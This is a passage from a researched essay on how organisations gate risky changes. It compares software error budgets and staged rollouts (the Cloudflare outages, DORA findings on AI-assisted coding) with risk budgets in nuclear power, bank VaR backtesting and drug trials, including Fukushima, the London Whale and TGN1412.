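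The gradual rollout of the permission change made the fault harder to diagnose. At first only some parts of the database produced bad files, so the network failed, recovered when a good file arrived, and failed again. The engineers suspected an attack. An automated test had detected the problem three minutes after the first errors, but almost three more hours passed before they stopped the bad files and sent out a good one. They spent nearly all the time in the formula above working out which change to reverse. If Cloudflare had released the file itself in stages, only the machines with the new version would have failed, and engineers could have identified the cause by comparing them with the rest.

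On December 5, Cloudflare engineers were gradually increasing how much of each request the company's firewall examines, to protect customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). During the rollout, they noticed that an internal testing tool did not support the larger size. The tool had no effect on customers, so they turned it off through a system that sends settings to every server within seconds. Turning it off triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years, and websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors for 25 minutes. This was equivalent to a complete outage of about seven minutes. If the engineers had first turned the tool off on 1% of servers, and taken just as long to respond, it would have been equivalent to a complete outage of about four seconds.

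To turn off the tool, the engineers used a killswitch, a control for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule. They followed the standard procedure, but nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before. After the November outage, Cloudflare had listed "more global kill switches" among its planned repairs. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) defends killswitches because engineers need ways to change a system that behaves unexpectedly, but warns that every reliability feature adds complexity and can cause new failures. An emergency control that people seldom use is also likely to be poorly tested.

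### Why configuration skipped the gates

In all four outages, data or settings reached the whole system without the staged rollout that the company used for code. This was mostly deliberate, because CrowdStrike and Cloudflare wanted to respond to attackers as fast as possible and Google's usage limits apply worldwide. Cloudflare concedes that instant global changes are useful in many cases but rarely necessary.

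The companies had reason to know that changing settings was dangerous. In its incident reviews, Google had traced almost as many outages to configuration changes as to new software versions. Whether a change counts as code or configuration depends on how engineers make it, and has little to do with how much damage it can do. Developers who called a launch a "flag flip" to avoid a launch review were exploiting the same weakness, though here the companies' own systems provided the exemption.

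The outages also shared a cause that a gate would have addressed only indirectly. In each case, software received unexpected data and failed completely instead of falling back on something safe. The companies could have looked for such weaknesses before a bad file exposed them, which would have been proactive in the sense used here. The staged rollouts that followed were reactive, since each company extended its gates after a large loss. CrowdStrike (2024) promised canaries for its content files within a week of the crash, and CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reported on August 6 that the company had added deployment layers and acceptance checks.

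Cloudflare did not make repairs quickly enough after its November outage to prevent another in December. It had already planned to roll out configuration changes in stages, but said after the second outage that this work was unfinished. It then locked down changes to its network, in effect freezing releases, and put the repairs ahead of all other work under the name "Code Orange: Fail Small".

Cloudflare (2026) announced on May 1 that the program was complete. A new tool called Snapstone packages configuration changes and releases them in stages, with health checks and automatic rollback. If a new file is unreadable, software keeps using the last good one. Cloudflare also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, and updates the least critical groups first. One such service went through more than 50 deployments in a week, so the added stages did not prevent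 frequent releases. In April, over 200 staff practiced the emergency procedures. These procedures had slowed the response to both outages because the company's security systems locked people out of the tools they needed.

Cloudflare says that this work would have prevented both outages. That seems plausible because the repairs closely match the causes, but it is the company's own judgment about two past events. Cloudflare had another outage on February 20, 2026, while the program was under way. The announcement says that "in most cases" configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly, so some still do. For the future, it may be more useful that engineers can add any newly discovered type of risky setting to Snapstone without first building a rollout system for it.

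### Toyota's line-stop cord

Toyota's assembly lines have a gate that any worker can trigger. A worker who notices something abnormal, such as a part that does not fit, pulls a cord beside the line. The worker does not need permission or proof that the car is defective. A team leader comes to help, and the line stops if they cannot solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work area.

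An automatic rollback responds only to measurements a team chose in advance, and a release freeze responds to the number of failures so far. Toyota's andon cord lets a worker act on an anomaly nobody anticipated, before it causes a loss. Most pulls don't stop the line for long, so Toyota can tolerate many false alarms. The cord also depends on managers not punishing workers for raising one.

Cloudflare's engineers encountered an anomaly of this kind on December 5, when their testing tool did not support the change they were rolling out. At Toyota, that might have been a reason to pull the cord. The engineers removed the tool and carried on. Their choice is understandable, because attackers could exploit the vulnerability while they waited, and the tool's limitation was unrelated to the error that caused the outage. Still, a short pause might have led someone to ask how the killswitch would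 behave. Once they used the killswitch, the change reached the whole network within about a minute, too quickly for anyone to intervene partway. A line-stop cord works only if changes spread slowly enough for people to notice a problem and respond.

### Whether speed costs reliability

Gates take time, but a company may not have to choose between releasing quickly and releasing safely. DORA, a research program that is now part of Google, has surveyed software professionals for more than a decade about how often their teams release, how long a change takes to reach users, how many releases fail and how quickly teams recover. Its best-known finding is that the teams that release most often also tend to have fewer failed releases.

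Speed and stability can occur together because a small change is easier to test than a large one, and if it fails, engineers have fewer places to look for the cause. Good tests and fast rollback also let teams release often and make each release safer. But if good engineering produces both speed and stability, a team that speeds up without better tests or rollback should not expect to become more stable.

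DORA's surveys also cast doubt on outside approval. In *Accelerate* (2018), a book based on the surveys, Forsgren, Humble and Kim reported that teams needing approval from an external manager or board released more slowly and took longer to restore service, and that their changes failed just as often. They recommended review by fellow developers, supported by automated checks. An outside board knows less about a change than the people who wrote it, and a long wait encourages developers to bundle many changes into one large release.

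This is a correlation, and companies with fragile systems may be more likely to set up boards. The finding also concerns ordinary failed changes, so a board meant to prevent one disaster in several decades could succeed without visibly changing the share of releases that fail.

DORA's findings on AI tools are less favorable. In its 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in the amount of software delivered and a 7.2% fall in delivery stability, according to TechTarget (2025). In 2025, AI adoption was associated with higher output but still with lower stability. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), which drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and over 100 hours of qualitative data, describes AI as an amplifier of what an organization already does well or badly. Google Cloud attributes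 the instability to the larger volume of changes, which overwhelms teams that lack strong automated tests and quick feedback.

DORA's 2025 report also found that good internal tools for building and releasing software went with better performance but more instability. DORA suggests this may be "risk compensation", in which people take more risks because they feel better protected. Teams may tolerate more failures when they can recover quickly and easily. An error budget encourages this tolerance, which is reasonable if the failures really do little harm, but dangerous if a team used to quick recovery meets a failure it cannot reverse.

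These surveys rely on people's reports about their own teams and cannot establish that AI caused the instability. Results from different years are also hard to compare because DORA added a measure in 2025 and dropped its categories of high and low performers, as DX's *What the 2025 DORA Report means for your AI strategy* (2025) notes. Perceptions can also change quickly. In a survey by the software company Atlassian, reported in IT Masters Mag's *Atlassian*, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Atlassian warns that its results reflect perceptions rather than measurements of respondents' systems.

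Some measurements from companies' systems come from interested parties. Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams, analyzed two years of data on about 22,000 developers. It found that the probability of an incident per merged change more than tripled, according to *AI Is Accelerating Software Development*, an opinion piece in Entrepreneur. An increase that large needs independent confirmation.

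### More code for the same reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses one company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change, which developers normally review before merging it into the main version of the program. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

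They reached the target in about ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they adopted AI, adjusted for company-wide trends, and attribute a gain of roughly 1.5 times to its use. They are more confident that there was a gain than they are of its size, because developers chose when to start using AI. The median code change also grew from 35 lines to 61, which is evidence that developers didn't game the target in the simplest way, by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

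The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The company kept the review gate, but AI replaced much of the human review.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. They warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects, outages, and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favorable case because it had many new projects and no limit on spending for AI tools. The results are therefore reassuring about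 common faults that appear within weeks, but provide little evidence about faults that are rare or slow to appear.

Other evidence suggests that the pressure on reviewers is widespread. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% of respondents reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source projects and found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Such pull requests passed faster and with less scrutiny when they came from contributors with little stake in the code than when they came from core members.

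When code review weakens, companies can rely more on later gates. Dauginis and Chen recommend canaries for this purpose in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* and report that their company, CloudKitchens, uses them for over 80% of its service releases. A canary will expose most of the common faults that a tired or hurried reviewer misses. But it can miss a crash caused by blank data, which a careful reviewer would have caught, because a day of normal traffic may contain no blank data. If AI increases the number of changes and humans examine fewer of them, more of the remaining faults will be ones that canaries are bad at finding.

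He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review, and how closely, alongside any target for output, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review. A company can measure review coverage every week, before a fault reaches any user, so coverage gives an earlier warning than a count of failed requests. At the company they studied, the mandate's only measure of progress was the number of merged pull requests, which kept rising as human review declined.

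## Risk budgets in nuclear power, banking and drug trials

A software company can usually change its own limits, for example by loosening a target that blocks a launch or letting some changes skip a gate. Nuclear operators, banks and drug companies have less freedom, because a regulator sets or approves many of their limits. They also cannot find a safe pace by counting failures, as Google does with its error budget, since one failure may be a reactor accident, a ruinous loss or a death.

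These industries therefore rely heavily on risk budgets, which limit the estimated risk of future harm. An operator may have to shut down a reactor that is running normally because its calculated risk has reached the limit. This makes a risk budget more proactive than an error budget, but its usefulness depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

### Nuclear power: time limits on repairs

Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down, so it always needs cooling. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel overheats and melts, which engineers call core damage. Plants guard against this by duplicating safety systems. For instance, a plant may have two sets of emergency pumps, either of which could cool the core alone. While one set is out for repair, the reactor runs as usual, but one more failure could leave it with no emergency pumps. The plant's license limits how long this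 hazard state can last.

The limit is traditionally a fixed time, such as seven days, after which the operator must shut the reactor down. A fixed time is easy to enforce, but it applies to one component at a time, regardless of what else is out of service, and it can force a shutdown that does little for safety.

In 2007 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted an industry method, NEI 06-09, that uses the plant's actual condition to calculate the time. The result is called a risk-informed completion time. The rules below come from the NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a template its staff use when they approve the method for a particular plant.

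The calculation needs a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how accidents could happen at the plant. Engineers list events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a loss of power from the grid. They follow each event through the possible successes and failures of the safety systems, then add the expected frequencies of the sequences that end in core damage to get the core damage frequency. To find the effect of a repair, they mark the component being repaired as unavailable and rerun the model.

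EPRI's *CRM Tutorial* (2026), from the electric power industry's research institute, gives the formula for the risk that builds up in the meantime:

added probability of core damage = (current frequency − normal frequency) × time

The limit for one repair is 1 in 100,000. Suppose a broken pump adds 2 in 10,000 a year to the core damage frequency. Then:

time allowed = 0.00001 / 0.0002 per year = 0.05 years, or about 18 days

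The added frequency corresponds to the burn rate of an error budget. After eight days, the repair has used 44% of the limit. If another component then fails and the added frequency rises to 5 in 10,000 a year, the remaining 56% lasts about four days, and the deadline moves from day 18 to day 12. The operator must redo the calculation within 12 hours of such a failure, and sometimes sooner. Under draft industry guidelines that Pietrangelo (2006) sent to the NRC, the clock restarts only when every component whose repair has run past its fixed time is working again, so an operator cannot reset it by repairing one such component while another is still broken.

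The limit on a single repair is one of several:

| Quantity | Limit | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Added probability of core damage during the repair | 1 in 1,000,000 | Reduce the risk, for instance by postponing other maintenance |
| Added probability of core damage during the repair | 1 in 100,000 | Finish the repair or shut down |
| Core damage frequency at any moment | 1 in 1,000 a year | Never enter such a condition voluntarily |
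| Length of the repair | 30 days | Finish the repair or shut down |
| Frequency added by all extended repairs together | 1 in 100,000 a year | Show in periodic reviews that the total stays below this |
| The plant's total core damage frequency | 1 in 10,000 a year | Show that the total is reasonably likely to be below this |

The limits are ten times stricter for accidents that would release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby could evacuate. In the example, the operator has to start reducing risk after less than two days. If both sets of pumps are out, the operator is not allowed to use the calculation.

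The 30-day cap applies even when the model would allow a longer repair. Without it, a repair that raised the frequency by only 1 in 100,000 a year could go on for a year. The cap sets the limit whenever the increase is below about 1.2 in 10,000 a year. According to the NRC's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Subcommittee on Reliability and Probabilistic Risk* (2007), staff told an advisory committee that 30 days gives the operator time to restore the system. That explains only why the cap is no shorter. The cap probably exists because the plant's license assumes two working sets of pumps, so leaving one broken for a year would amount to redesigning the plant. The cap also limits the harm if the model is wrong, because it does not depend on the model.

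The NRC's staff considered abolishing the old fixed times but kept them for a related reason. If somebody discovered a fault in the calculating tool itself, the plant would immediately need another rule to follow.

Permanent changes to a plant have separate limits. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, lets an operator propose a change that raises the core damage frequency by less than 1 in 1,000,000 a year, even if nobody has calculated the plant's total. If the increase is between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year, the operator must also show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 a year. The NRC would not normally consider a larger increase. It calls the boundaries between these ranges "intentionally blurry", because the estimates are too rough to decide a close case.

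Operators build the models and do the calculations, but they need the NRC's permission before using a method it has not already approved. When NRC staff audited the South Texas Project, a pilot plant for the program, the operator had already calculated results for about 20,000 combinations of equipment. The auditors found the program adequate overall, but the model did not fully cover some of the plant's rules. The operator could not use calculated times for those rules until it had improved the model. In 2016 the NRC suspended its approval of one version of the industry's standard application, and a revised version followed in 2018. Inspectors still check the calculations afterwards. Under NRC guidance (2026), they measure a mistake in a plant's assessment of maintenance risk by the added probability of core damage.

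### Fukushima and the accident record

A risk model covers only the causes that the modelers thought of and chose to include. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the power grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as intended. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami about 14 meters high hit the plant, which its owner had prepared for waves of about 6 meters. The water disabled nearly all of the generators, along with electrical panels and batteries, and three reactors melted down over the following days.

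A flood that reaches all three generator rooms disables all three generators, so the chance of losing them all is roughly the chance of such a flood. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If the generators failed independently, and each failed to start one time in 100, all three would fail together only one time in a million. The NRC makes some allowance for common-cause failures in the repair program. If a component breaks unexpectedly and the operator has not yet found out whether its twin has the same fault, the operator must either raise the calculated risk or take extra precautions.

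In 2008, engineers working for Tokyo Electric Power, the owner of the Fukushima plant, had estimated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 meters was possible. Managers responded by asking for more study. Risk assessments for Japanese plants at the time dealt mainly with failures that begin inside the plant, so a repair time calculated from one would have been reassuring but irrelevant to the accident.

Regulators guard against omissions mainly through defense in depth, which means using several independent layers of protection so that safety doesn't depend on any single one. The NRC justifies this partly on the grounds that some failures may be unforeseen and therefore missing from every model. After Fukushima, an NRC task force recommended a better balance between defense in depth and the agency's emphasis on risk calculations. The NRC later issued a general rule requiring plants to be able to limit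 the damage from events more severe than those they were designed to withstand.

Critics compare the models' results with the accident record. Power reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and three accidents have wrecked the core of a large reactor: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima. That is one accident in about 6,700 reactor-years, or one wrecked core in 4,000 if Fukushima's three reactors are counted separately. The NRC's guideline for a plant is less than one in 10,000 reactor-years, and many plants calculate a much lower rate.

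How badly the accident record conflicts with the models depends on which rate is being tested. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of accidents worldwide by now is two, and the chance of three or more is about 32%. At 1 in 100,000, the expected number is 0.2, and the chance of three or more is about 0.1%. The record is therefore compatible with the NRC's guideline, but very hard to reconcile with a worldwide average rate ten times lower.

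Defenders of the models object to using a worldwide average accident rate. Chernobyl's reactor was of a Soviet design that no Western regulator would have licensed, and plants everywhere made changes after Three Mile Island, so the average mixes reactors that have little in common. That is a fair objection to applying the historical rate to a modern plant. Critics reply, also fairly, that each accident involved something analysts had left out or thought negligible, and that fixing that omission afterwards is no evidence that there are no others.

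The small number of accidents makes the argument hard to settle. The count excludes smaller reactors that had partial meltdowns, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, and including them would raise the rate. On the other hand, the calculated rate has fallen since 2011, because reactors have run for thousands of reactor-years without another such accident. If all of the roughly 95 power reactors in the United States were exactly at the guideline, the country would expect about one core damage accident a century. Its regulator could therefore misjudge the risk by a factor of three for decades without finding out from experience.

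### Banking: value at risk and the Basel zones

Banks can check their estimates far more often, because they see trading results every day. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a bank should exceed on only a small, stated share of days, according to its model. If a trading desk has a one-day VaR of $10 million at 99%, it should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 100, but VaR does not measure how much more.

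Bank managers use value at risk (VaR) as a risk budget. They give each trading desk a VaR limit, and a desk that exceeds it is supposed to reduce its positions. Regulators let some banks use the same kind of model to calculate how much capital they must hold against trading losses. Because capital is expensive, this gives a bank a reason to prefer a model that produces low risk estimates.

Regulators therefore test the models against results. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) introduced the usual test, which national regulators have since adopted. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *CA-9.6 Backtesting*, for instance, has banks compare each day's trading result with that day's VaR over 250 business days, about a year. A day when the loss exceeds VaR is an exception. The number of exceptions puts the model in one of three zones,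 and the zone determines a multiplier that scales the bank's capital requirement. The multipliers below are from the current rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS).

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | No evidence of a problem |
| Yellow (amber in the current rules) | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | The model could be right or wrong |
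| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | The model is almost certainly wrong |

A correct model should have 2.5 exceptions in 250 days, but chance will sometimes produce more. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions is:

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding up the results for zero to four exceptions gives 89.2%. A perfectly correct model therefore leaves the green zone about 11% of the time, or one year in nine. The same formula shows how well the test catches a model that understates risk:

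| Share of days on which losses really exceed VaR | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the model is correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |

A model with twice as many bad days as it should have still has a 44% chance of a green result. Lowering the boundary would catch more bad models but also penalize more good ones, as with a canary release. The yellow zone is a sensible way to handle this. *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, from the Saudi central bank (SAMA), encourages a bank in that zone to present more information about its model before the regulator acts. The Central Bank of Bahrain likewise treats a yellow result as a reason to ask questions, not a definite finding.

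The test is weaker in practice than the table suggests. Large losses tend to cluster. A crisis can produce several bad days in a fortnight, while in a calm market a model may go years without an exception and look excellent. The test also counts a loss of $11 million and a loss of $1 billion as one exception each. The Basel Committee has since based capital requirements on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, but it still uses VaR to assign the zones.

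### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on trades that had breached its own risk limits months earlier. The traders worked in London for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested surplus deposits. They had built huge positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Other traders nicknamed one of the group the London Whale. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, is the fullest public account.

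In January 2012 the office exceeded its own VaR limit and pushed the bank over its limit as well. The office should have reduced its positions. Instead, according to passages of the report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013), analysts concluded that the existing model overstated the risk, and the office hurriedly adopted a new one at the end of the month. The bank did not get the approval it needed from its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The new model roughly halved the office's VaR, from about $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach without reducing the positions, which the traders later enlarged.

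The analysts may have sincerely believed that the old model was too cautious, as models sometimes are. But people rarely look for faults in a model that lets them trade more, so a change made during a breach needs more scrutiny than usual, and this one got less. JPMorgan's own review later found mistakes in the new model's spreadsheets. One step divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, as the modeler had intended, which made prices look less volatile than they were. The bank went back to the old model in May.

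When a Google team loosens its SLO to resume releases, everyone can see that the target has changed. JPMorgan instead kept the limit and changed how it measured risk, which made the office appear to be back within the limit. According to the extracts on Naked Capitalism, managers also largely ignored breaches of other limits or ended them by raising the limits.

JPMorgan's limits did not require anyone to stop trading. The bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told the subcommittee that a breach should lead to a conversation rather than an automatic freeze, as quoted in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*. Many software companies treat an exhausted error budget in a similar way, which can work if the conversation takes place. The subcommittee found few emails or calls in which anyone asked whether the trading strategy made sense as VaR climbed.

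Another of the bank's risk gauges gave a better warning. In February 2012 it projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion, very close to the eventual figure, but a key risk manager dismissed it as "garbage", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*.

Outside supervision did not make up for this. Treasury & Risk (2013) reports that Dimon ordered staff to stop sending the OCC certain data because he thought it was too much information, though the bank also cited a data breach. The subcommittee also criticized the OCC for failing to discover and properly investigate the trades, according to the Los Angeles Times (2013). The Basel zones were of little use because a count of exceptions over 250 days reacts too slowly when a bank has used a model for only a few weeks.

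### Drug trials: raising the dose in steps

When a drug is first tested in people, its hazards are unknown because people sometimes react differently from the cells and animals it was tested on. Researchers therefore use dose escalation. They give a few volunteers a dose far below the one that harmed animals, wait, and raise it in steps if nothing serious happens. This resembles a canary release, except that the dose rises as well as the number of people exposed.

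Many cancer trials use a simple version that researchers call 3+3. Three patients receive a dose, and if none of them has a severe side effect, the next three receive a higher one. If one patient has a severe side effect, three more receive the same dose, and researchers go higher only if all three are well. If two or more patients at a dose have severe side effects, they stop raising it. When a dose severely harms a patient with probability p, the chance that the trial moves on to a higher one is:

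P = (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

The chance that researchers will move to a higher dose is 91% if the current dose severely harms 10% of patients, 49% if it harms 30%, and 17% if it harms half. The design allows such errors because the next dose is only somewhat higher, and harm at that dose will probably stop the trial. Patients with advanced cancer may also accept risks that a healthy volunteer should not.

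A regulator and an ethics committee must approve the trial plan, including the doses, before anyone receives the drug. The trial doctors can stop dosing at any time, and any volunteer can leave.

### Monitoring boards and alpha spending

Later trials may involve thousands of patients, and usually neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. This prevents bias, but it also means the doctors could miss a pattern of harm. Many large trials therefore have a monitoring board of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the drug, who look at the results for each group while the trial is running. The board recommends whether to continue. The sponsor, usually the drug's maker or a public research body, formally decides, but would find it hard to justify ignoring advice to stop.

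The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in the United States is a strong argument for such boards. Doctors had been prescribing certain drugs to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. In 1989 the board recommended stopping two of the drugs after 56 of 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, so anyone who judged them by that measurement alone would have thought they were working.

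Testing a drug trial's results repeatedly raises the chance of a false conclusion. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance, called alpha, of concluding that a useless drug has an effect. If they test the results at four equally spaced points and stop the first time the results pass the usual 5% test, that chance rises to about 13%, because random variation could produce a passing result at any of the four points.

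Alpha spending treats the 5% as a budget for the whole trial. Before the trial starts, researchers choose how much of it they may have used by each stage. The statisticians Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed the general method in 1983, and one of their spending rules is:

alpha spent = 2 − 2Φ(1.96 / √t)

Here t is the share of the planned data collected so far, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

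| Share of data collected | Alpha spent so far | Alpha left |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.009% | 4.991% |
| 50% | 0.56% | 4.44% |
| 75% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| 100% | 5% | 0% |

At the first look, the board would recommend stopping for success only if a useless drug would produce such a result by chance less than about once in 11,000 trials. Looking early therefore leaves almost the whole budget for the end of the trial. Boards often accept weaker evidence for stopping when the drug seems to be doing harm, because continuing would mean giving patients something that may kill them just to be more certain of the harm.

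Alpha spending budgets for false conclusions, not injuries, so a trial can stay within its budget even if patients are harmed. It is much harder to manipulate than VaR or an SLO because researchers commit to the total and the spending rule before they have any results. The alpha they spend is also not restored after four weeks, as an SLO's error budget can be. If they changed the rule because the drug had narrowly missed its threshold, regulators would have good reason to reject the result.

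### TGN1412

TGN1412 was an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped would treat leukemia and rheumatoid arthritis. It activated T cells, which direct much of the immune response. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and TeGenero chose a first human dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth as much. The UK regulator approved the trial.

On March 13, 2006, at Northwick Park Hospital in London, staff gave the drug to six healthy men and a placebo to two others, at intervals of about ten minutes. About five minutes after the last man's dose, the first developed a headache. All six men given the drug then had a violent immune reaction and organ failure. They survived, though one lost his toes and parts of several fingers.

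The large safety margin gave no protection because TeGenero had calculated it from a dose that was harmless to monkeys. Later research found that the T cells mainly responsible for the reaction carry the drug's target in people but not in those monkeys. An expert group appointed by the UK government estimated that the starting dose was enough to occupy about 90% of the target molecules on the men's T cells. The group recommended that, in addition to finding a harmless dose in animals, researchers estimate the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people, and start from the lower of the two when a drug is risky.

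The timing made it worse, and this could have been corrected without understanding the drug at all. If every dose causes a reaction after a delay, then:

people dosed before the first reaction = 1 + (delay / interval), rounded down

Effects took about 75 minutes to appear, but the trial dosed participants 10 minutes apart, so all eight had received their doses before the first effects appeared. With a two-hour interval, only one would have. The trial staged the doses, but the stages were too close together for anybody to learn from one before starting the next.

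European regulators' 2007 guidance recommends giving the drug to one person first and observing them before treating the rest of the group. This adds only a day or so to a development program that lasts years, but it doesn't help with harm that takes longer to appear. In a first human trial in Rennes, France, in January 2016, volunteers were taking a drug every day, and groups on lower doses had finished without serious trouble. On the fifth day, one man in a higher-dose group went to the hospital. The next morning, before they knew how ill he was, staff gave the five others another dose. The man died, and four of the five others had neurological symptoms. Regulators revised the guidance the following year. In Rennes, staff needed a rule to stop dosing everyone until they could explain why one volunteer had fallen ill, as well as a rule about spacing doses.

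### Who sets, measures and stops

The three industries divide control in different ways, and the differences help explain what went wrong.

| | Nuclear repairs | Bank trading | Drug trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | The regulator | Regulators set capital rules, and the bank sets its trading limits | The sponsor proposes doses and stopping rules, and a regulator and an ethics committee approve them |
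| Who measures | The operator, with methods the regulator has approved | The bank, with a model the regulator has approved | Trial doctors, with an independent board in many large trials |
| Who can stop the work | The operator must shut down when time runs out, and the regulator can order it to | The bank's managers, and in serious cases the regulator | The doctors, the sponsor, the ethics committee and the regulator |
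| What data the estimate rests on | Plentiful records of component failures, and very few accidents | Daily market results, with few crises | Animals and cells at first, then the volunteers themselves |

In all three industries, the organization under the limit does much of the measuring, because it has the equipment, records and staff. Outside control over the method matters more than who does the calculation. A nuclear operator that wanted to halve its calculated risk in the middle of a repair would have to use an approved method or wait for permission, and the time allowed for the repair would probably run out before permission came. JPMorgan was also supposed to ask permission, but it changed its model without asking, and its regulator did not step in while the traders added to their positions.

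The power to stop also works best when nobody has to make a new decision to use it. A reactor's license requires the shutdown, so a manager who wants to keep running must get an exception. At JPMorgan, the traders could keep trading unless someone intervened, and the people best placed to intervene had reason to hope the positions would recover.

Stronger regulators would not have been enough at Fukushima or Northwick Park. The risk estimates left out the cause of the harm from the start, so nobody had to change a model during a breach, and an independent reviewer using the same data could easily have approved the estimates. The protections that could have helped did not depend on them. Watertight generator rooms would have worked whatever the calculated chance of a tsunami. A two-hour gap between doses would have spared five men a reaction that nobody had predicted, because the first man's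 injury would have revealed the danger. Nuclear operators cannot learn about core damage this way, since no version of the accident is small enough to try first.

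## Why budgets fail for rare and severe harm

Error budgets and risk budgets become unreliable when the harm is rare and severe. A team may have almost nothing to count, or may count failures that have little to do with the worst outcome. One loss may be larger than all the earlier ones combined, or impossible to undo. A team that calculates the risk instead of counting failures may get the calculation wrong.

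### Small failures and large ones

An error budget protects a service from a large outage only if reducing small failures also makes a large one less likely. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein questions this link in *Error budgets and the legacy of Herbert Heinrich* (Surfing Complexity, 2021). Heinrich worked for an American insurance company and studied thousands of workplace accident claims in the 1920s. He reported that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. This ratio became known as the accident triangle, and many safety managers concluded that reducing minor accidents would reduce major ones in proportion.

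Hochstein argues that error budgets rest on the same assumption, although their users rarely state it. A near miss causes no failed requests, so it uses none of the budget, and a major outage uses all of it at once. The budget therefore gives information only about minor incidents. If minor incidents have different causes from major ones, a team can meet its SLO every month without reducing the risk of the outage that would harm it most.

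He supports this with four cases from a book by the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon went six years without injuries or incidents before it exploded in 2010. US airlines with more nonfatal incidents had lower death rates. In Finnish construction, deaths were lower where accident rates were higher. British construction companies with a zero-accident policy had more deaths and major injuries than companies without one. The last case may partly reflect reporting, since a zero target gives people a reason to keep quiet about minor injuries.

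The Deepwater Horizon's safety record was good only when measured by worker injuries. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* (2012) reports that the well's owner, BP, and the rig's operator, Transocean, mainly tracked these injuries, such as those from falls and dropped objects. On the day of the explosion, which killed 11 people, company officials were on the rig partly to praise the crew for having no injuries that caused missed work. The Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012) reports that six weeks earlier, on March 8, oil and gas had flowed up the same well for 33 minutes before anyone noticed. Engineers call this a kick, and it can lead to a blowout. The rig's history is good evidence that falls do not predict blowouts, but it is not evidence against using kicks to predict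 them.

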